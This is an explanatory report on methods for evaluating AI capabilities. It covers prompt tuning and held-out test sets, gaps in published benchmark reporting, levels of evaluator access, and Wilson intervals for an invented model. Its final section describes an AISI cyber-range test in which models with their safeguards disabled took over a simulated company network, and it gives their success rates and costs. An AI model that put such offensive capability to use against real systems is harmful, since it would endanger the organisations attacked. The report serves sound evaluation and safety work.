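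A larger tuning set reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. On 296 tasks, the best of the same 20 prompts would score about 30% on average, still five points too high. So evaluators shouldn't report the tuning score as the result, however many tasks it covers.

People also fit prompts to particular tasks. For example, someone might notice three wrong answers in miles and add a reminder to convert to kilometres. The reminder will help with those three tasks and perhaps with few others. Its fit to those three won't inflate a score on unseen tasks, provided that the unseen tasks aren't near copies of the tuning tasks. If a suite contains five versions of one puzzle, all five should go into either the tuning set or the test set.

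The percentages are a rule of thumb. The Network adds that a set's absolute size usually matters more, so a team with 40,000 tasks wouldn't need 30,000 of them for tuning. A small evaluation set makes the final result imprecise. With 100 tasks, the uncertainty is about nine percentage points either way, and halving it would take about 400 tasks.

An evaluation set also becomes less reliable when it is reused. If the team is disappointed by its final score, improves the prompt and runs the same 100 tasks again, it has begun to tune on them. One solution is to let somebody else hold the tasks. In July 2026, NIST started a programme that tests models on data their developers never see, beginning with models that handle images as well as text. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that one aim is to keep the test data out of the models' training.

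### What published results leave out

Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 published results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, and checked which ones came with the minimum information needed to rerun the test. For ordinary benchmarks, that minimum was only the temperature and maximum output length. For agents, it also included the scaffold, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

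At least one of these items was missing for 96.5% of the combinations. The output limit was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%. Every result for an agent lacked the plan and the limits, a serious omission because agents' scores depend so much on the budget. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, the developers supplied none of the basic settings, and the outsiders supplied 16.6% on average.

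These figures may understate what developers have disclosed, because the audit measures only what readers can find in a standard place. The database takes in converted test logs, scraped leaderboards and community contributions, so it may lack a setting that a developer reported deep inside a long document. But a reader comparing two models will rarely search a 200-page document for the temperature.

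Background information was also scarce. Reuel and colleagues listed 28 items that help in interpreting a score, such as the benchmark's purpose and known limitations, and the median benchmark had 10.7% of them. Even a benchmark's name can be too vague. One of their examples is the statement that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH. That figure is actually its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, in a collection of results from the company Artificial Analysis.

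Outside checks are rare. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same metric, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than a threshold of 5%. That threshold makes no allowance for chance. If a model had a 31% chance of succeeding at each of 100 tasks, two testers who used exactly the same method would differ by more than five points about 40% of the time. Without the settings and the number of attempts, nobody can tell which of the 94 disagreements need explaining.

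Academic papers also often omit details about their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched 112,303 records published between January 2022 and April 2026 and identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the date of the tests. For models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% of the full papers disclosed whether it was on, but only 2.2% of the abstracts did.

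To show how this misleads people, they describe an imaginary clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small model, without a reasoning mode, tools or web search. The abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that AI fails at it. A doctor who reads either would reasonably conclude that much better systems, which the study never tested, fail too.

The median paper tested a model that scored 10.45 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the best model available at the time. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the testing dates, but for the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an Epoch score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who record dates may also be more careful to test recent models, so the smaller figure isn't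 necessarily typical. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the studies, and they don't claim to know how many conclusions would change with a better model.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a checklist of 13 items about the model and the test conditions. Researchers could add it to existing medical standards, such as CONSORT-AI for clinical trials, or use it alone when, as is common, they simply try a named model on a practical task. Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to enforce the checklist and funders to make it a condition of grants, which would probably improve compliance more than another voluntary form would.

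### What access evaluators have

Some information is missing from reports because the evaluators never had it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate three things a developer can give an outside evaluator: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine the first two into three levels. The EU code requires signatories to provide "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues think their levels correspond to these terms.

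| Level | What the evaluator can do | Information | Term in the EU code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send inputs and read outputs | Minimal | Best practice | Minor updates; models that pose little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Also see some internal quantities, such as the probabilities of tokens | Substantial | State of the art | Large improvements in capability |
| AL3 | Also record all activations and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | More innovative | Step changes in capability; releases that depend on the results |

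The level of access limits which claims an evaluator can test. An outsider at AL1 could have obtained the invented scores of 12, 31 and 47, but not the 70, which required fine-tuning. The interventions that test for a shared cause inside a network would also need AL3. An evaluator with only the public version of a model may not even be able to measure the 31 accurately, since filters can hide what the model can do and usage limits can keep the evaluator from making enough attempts.

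The time evaluators have for testing also matters. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is at the low end of their scale. The high end is more than 20 working days, which would allow evaluators to design tests for the particular model, find mistakes in them and run them again.

Giving evaluators more access creates risks for the developer. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and a dishonest evaluator could plan a real attack with a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues think that precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms, would probably address most of these risks. Developers already take some of them. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*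 that developers often give US government testers models with reduced safeguards or none.

### What evaluators still disagree about

Harding and Sharadin would test each model under its own best conditions, while the HELM project gave every model the same prompts. The Network separates producing answers from grading them. Evaluators should always grade models in the same way, but whether they should also use the same prompts depends on what they want to know. They have to keep the settings fixed to find out which prompt suits a product, but a prompt that suits a model badly is uninformative about what that model can do. This distinction is sensible, but evaluators who tune prompts for each model separately also need to report how many they tried on each, since trying more prompts on one model than another can explain a difference in scores.

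Openness can conflict with security. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises a 2025 meeting of the Network's members in San Diego. They agreed that evaluators should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, but not on what to withhold when repeating it would mean reproducing a dangerous capability. Evaluators can avoid much of this conflict by reporting facts about the search without publishing the prompts. The exact wording that makes a model write attack code could help an attacker a great deal. It would help an attacker far less to know that a team of four tried 60 prompts over two weeks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run, and readers need those details to judge a negative result. Evaluators could share the wording in confidence with a regulator or a second evaluator.

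Nobody has settled how thorough an evaluator with little money should be. The Network suggests running a small trial before a full test, but it doesn't say which steps to drop when money is short or whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. The answer probably depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. With the budget for ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, the invented team could instead make one attempt at each of 1,000. That would narrow the uncertainty about the model's success rate from nine points to about three, but the team wouldn't learn what the model can achieve in ten attempts or how consistent it is. In *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the American draft, Princeton researchers argue that accuracy alone isn't an adequate objective and that evaluators should aim to measure reliability too. Measuring reliability requires repeated attempts at the same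 task.

The last dispute is about failed attempts at elicitation. The Network wants evaluators to keep clear records of the settings they tried and discarded, so that others can judge whether the test was fair. Evaluators can keep such records without publishing them, and AISI shares its negative results internally. Reuel and colleagues deliberately leave pilot runs and changes of plan out of their standard fields, because published documents seldom include these details and they fear that evaluators would ignore a form that required them. They rely on preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before the test. None of the benchmarks in their database had a link to a preregistered plan.

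Evaluators seem to have no clear duty to publish their failed attempts. Leaving them out is usually harmless when the claim is that a model can do something. One reliable method is enough to show this, and 19 failed prompts don't weaken the claim if the team tested the twentieth on unseen tasks. When the claim is that a model can't do something, the failed attempts are the evidence, and a reader who doesn't know what they were has to trust the evaluator's judgement. The same is true of comparisons between models that evaluators tuned separately. It would be reasonable to require a summary of failed methods for these comparisons and for claims that a model can't do something, and to leave it optional for claims that a model can.

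### The invented model's report

A useful report on the invented model would fit on a page. The details that earlier examples left open are filled in here.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the team tested | One fixed version of the weights, run on the team's own computers, with no tools, scaffold or filter |
| Purpose | To find out how many tasks of this kind the model solves with a good prompt and one attempt |
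| Tasks | 400 from one source, divided at random: 4 exploratory, 296 tuning, 100 evaluation |
| Method kept | A prompt that asks for a plan and states the answer format (34% on the tuning set) |
| Methods dropped | 11 other wordings (best 27%), 5 prompts with solved examples (best 29%), 3 that asked the model to check its answer (best 30%) |
| Budget | At most 8,000 tokens per attempt; 5,920 tuning attempts; three working days |
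| Safeguards | Refusal training left in place; no refusals in the transcripts |
| Checks | Staff read all 69 failures and 15 of the 31 successes, and found no cheating or grading errors |

The team then reports its results on the 100 evaluation tasks. It chose all four conditions beforehand, so it can't report only the one with the best result.

| Conditions | Tasks solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
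| Default prompt, one attempt | 12 | 7% to 20% |
| Tuned prompt, one attempt | 31 | 23% to 41% |
| Tuned prompt, ten attempts, any success counts | 47 | 38% to 57% |
| After fine-tuning on the other 300 tasks, one attempt | 70 | 60% to 78% |

The intervals come from a standard formula named after the statistician Edwin Wilson. If q is the share of n tasks that the model solved, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the limits are

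[q + z²/(2n) ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For 31 of 100, this is (0.329 ± 0.093)/1.038, or about 23% to 41%.

The interval estimates accuracy on the larger collection of tasks from which the 100 came. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) explains a distinction that NIST drew in February between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on similar questions in general. If the model always gave the same answers, its accuracy on these 100 tasks would be exactly 31%, but its accuracy on similar tasks could still be anywhere from 23% to 41%. NIST recommends statistical models that often measure the uncertainty more precisely, and illustrates them with the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. With a single attempt at each task, the simpler formula is probably good enough.

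These numbers support only some of the claims that readers will want to make about what the model can do.

| Kind of claim | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | With the tuned prompt and one attempt each, the model solved 31 of 100 unseen tasks | The model can do 31% of the work in this field |
| Elicited | The best of 20 prompts raised the score from 12 to 31 | No prompt would raise it above 31 |
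| Conditional | If someone fine-tuned the model on the same 300 tasks, it would solve about 60% to 78% of similar ones | The model could already solve them before fine-tuning |
| Causal | Changing the prompt caused the score to rise | One skill inside the model produced all 31 successes |
| Negative | The model failed at 53 tasks ten times each with the tuned prompt | The model can't solve those 53 tasks |

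The elicited claim would be stronger if the team also reported results for each task. Suppose the model solved 10 tasks with both prompts, 2 only with the default and 21 only with the tuned prompt. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 2 would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. The record of dropped methods roughly indicates whether more prompts would have helped. Three quite different approaches all scored between 27% and 30% on the tuning set, which suggests that the easy gains had already been found, but 20 prompts and three days are a small search compared with what a determined attacker would do.

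The conditional claim describes what a thief with similar examples could get, and a thief with better examples might get more. The claim does not establish whether the original model already had the skill. The team could test that only with a control model.

The causal claim about the prompt is well supported because the team changed the prompt and kept the weights and tasks the same. The scores also support the production claim, that something in the model helped to produce the successes, because the model had no calculator or scaffold to supply the answers. The scores provide no evidence about how many skills were involved. To learn that, the team would need experiments inside the network, or at least scores on tasks chosen to separate one skill from another.

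The claim that a model cannot do a task is the easiest to get wrong. After fine-tuning, the model solved 70 tasks. It had previously solved only 47 within ten attempts, so at least 23 of the 70 must come from the 53 it had failed ten times. If the team had published a list of those 53 as tasks the model "cannot do", and had meant this to cover anyone who could train the weights, at least 23 entries would have been false. Ten failures with one prompt are also weak evidence that an eleventh attempt would fail, since the success rate at a task could still be as high as 26%.

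Many people will read only one sentence of the report. According to AISI, the Network's members agreed that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings. The team could write, "With the best of 20 prompts and one attempt per task, the model solved 31 of 100 unseen tasks, which suggests a rate of 23% to 41% on similar tasks." It should not shorten this to "the model has a 31% capability".

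### AISI's report on Zero Energy

A real report from December 2026 can be read in the same way. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's models attacked Zero Energy, a simulated company network. An earlier network, The Last Ones, was small and weakly defended, and AISI has since built a series of harder ones. Zero Energy is the hardest so far. It has stronger security, and its designers didn't plant a route for an attacker to find.

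GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut one other run short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI disabled the models' safeguards against cyberattacks and warns that the results don't reflect how the public versions would perform. The runs had no internet access. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, the network had no cloud systems, defenders or real users.

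AISI also disclosed a mistake in setting up the test. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's explanation that the mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, though no login details. The models began from "a position of assumed compromise", as if someone had already broken in.

The 12 successes in 12 runs are therefore strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over this network from a starting point inside it. They imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate above 78% under these conditions, by the same reasoning that puts an upper bound on the rate after a run of failures. AISI calls its results a floor, but the floor applies only to an attacker who is already inside. These runs don't establish any minimum success rate above zero for an attacker who starts outside.

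The unfinished run is a smaller example of why reports should state what they exclude. Leaving it out is reasonable, because the fault had nothing to do with the model. With 11 successes out of 11, the lower bound for GPT-6 Astra is 76%. Counting the unfinished run as a failure would lower the bound to 66%. Because AISI reported the run, readers can do this calculation and see that the main conclusion still holds.

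GPT-5.6 Sol's failures support a claim about progress only if it had the same starting point and a comparable budget. Even then, they would show only that it didn't solve this network under these conditions, not that it was unable to solve it.

The headline of Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* gives the time of the fastest of 12 runs, and that run cost about $50. The article explains further down that the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, so an attacker would usually need more time and money than the fastest run did. The median cost for GPT-6 Astra was $429.

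Mathur says AISI plans to isolate the network better in the next version and to test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. This should show how much of the difficulty lies in getting in.
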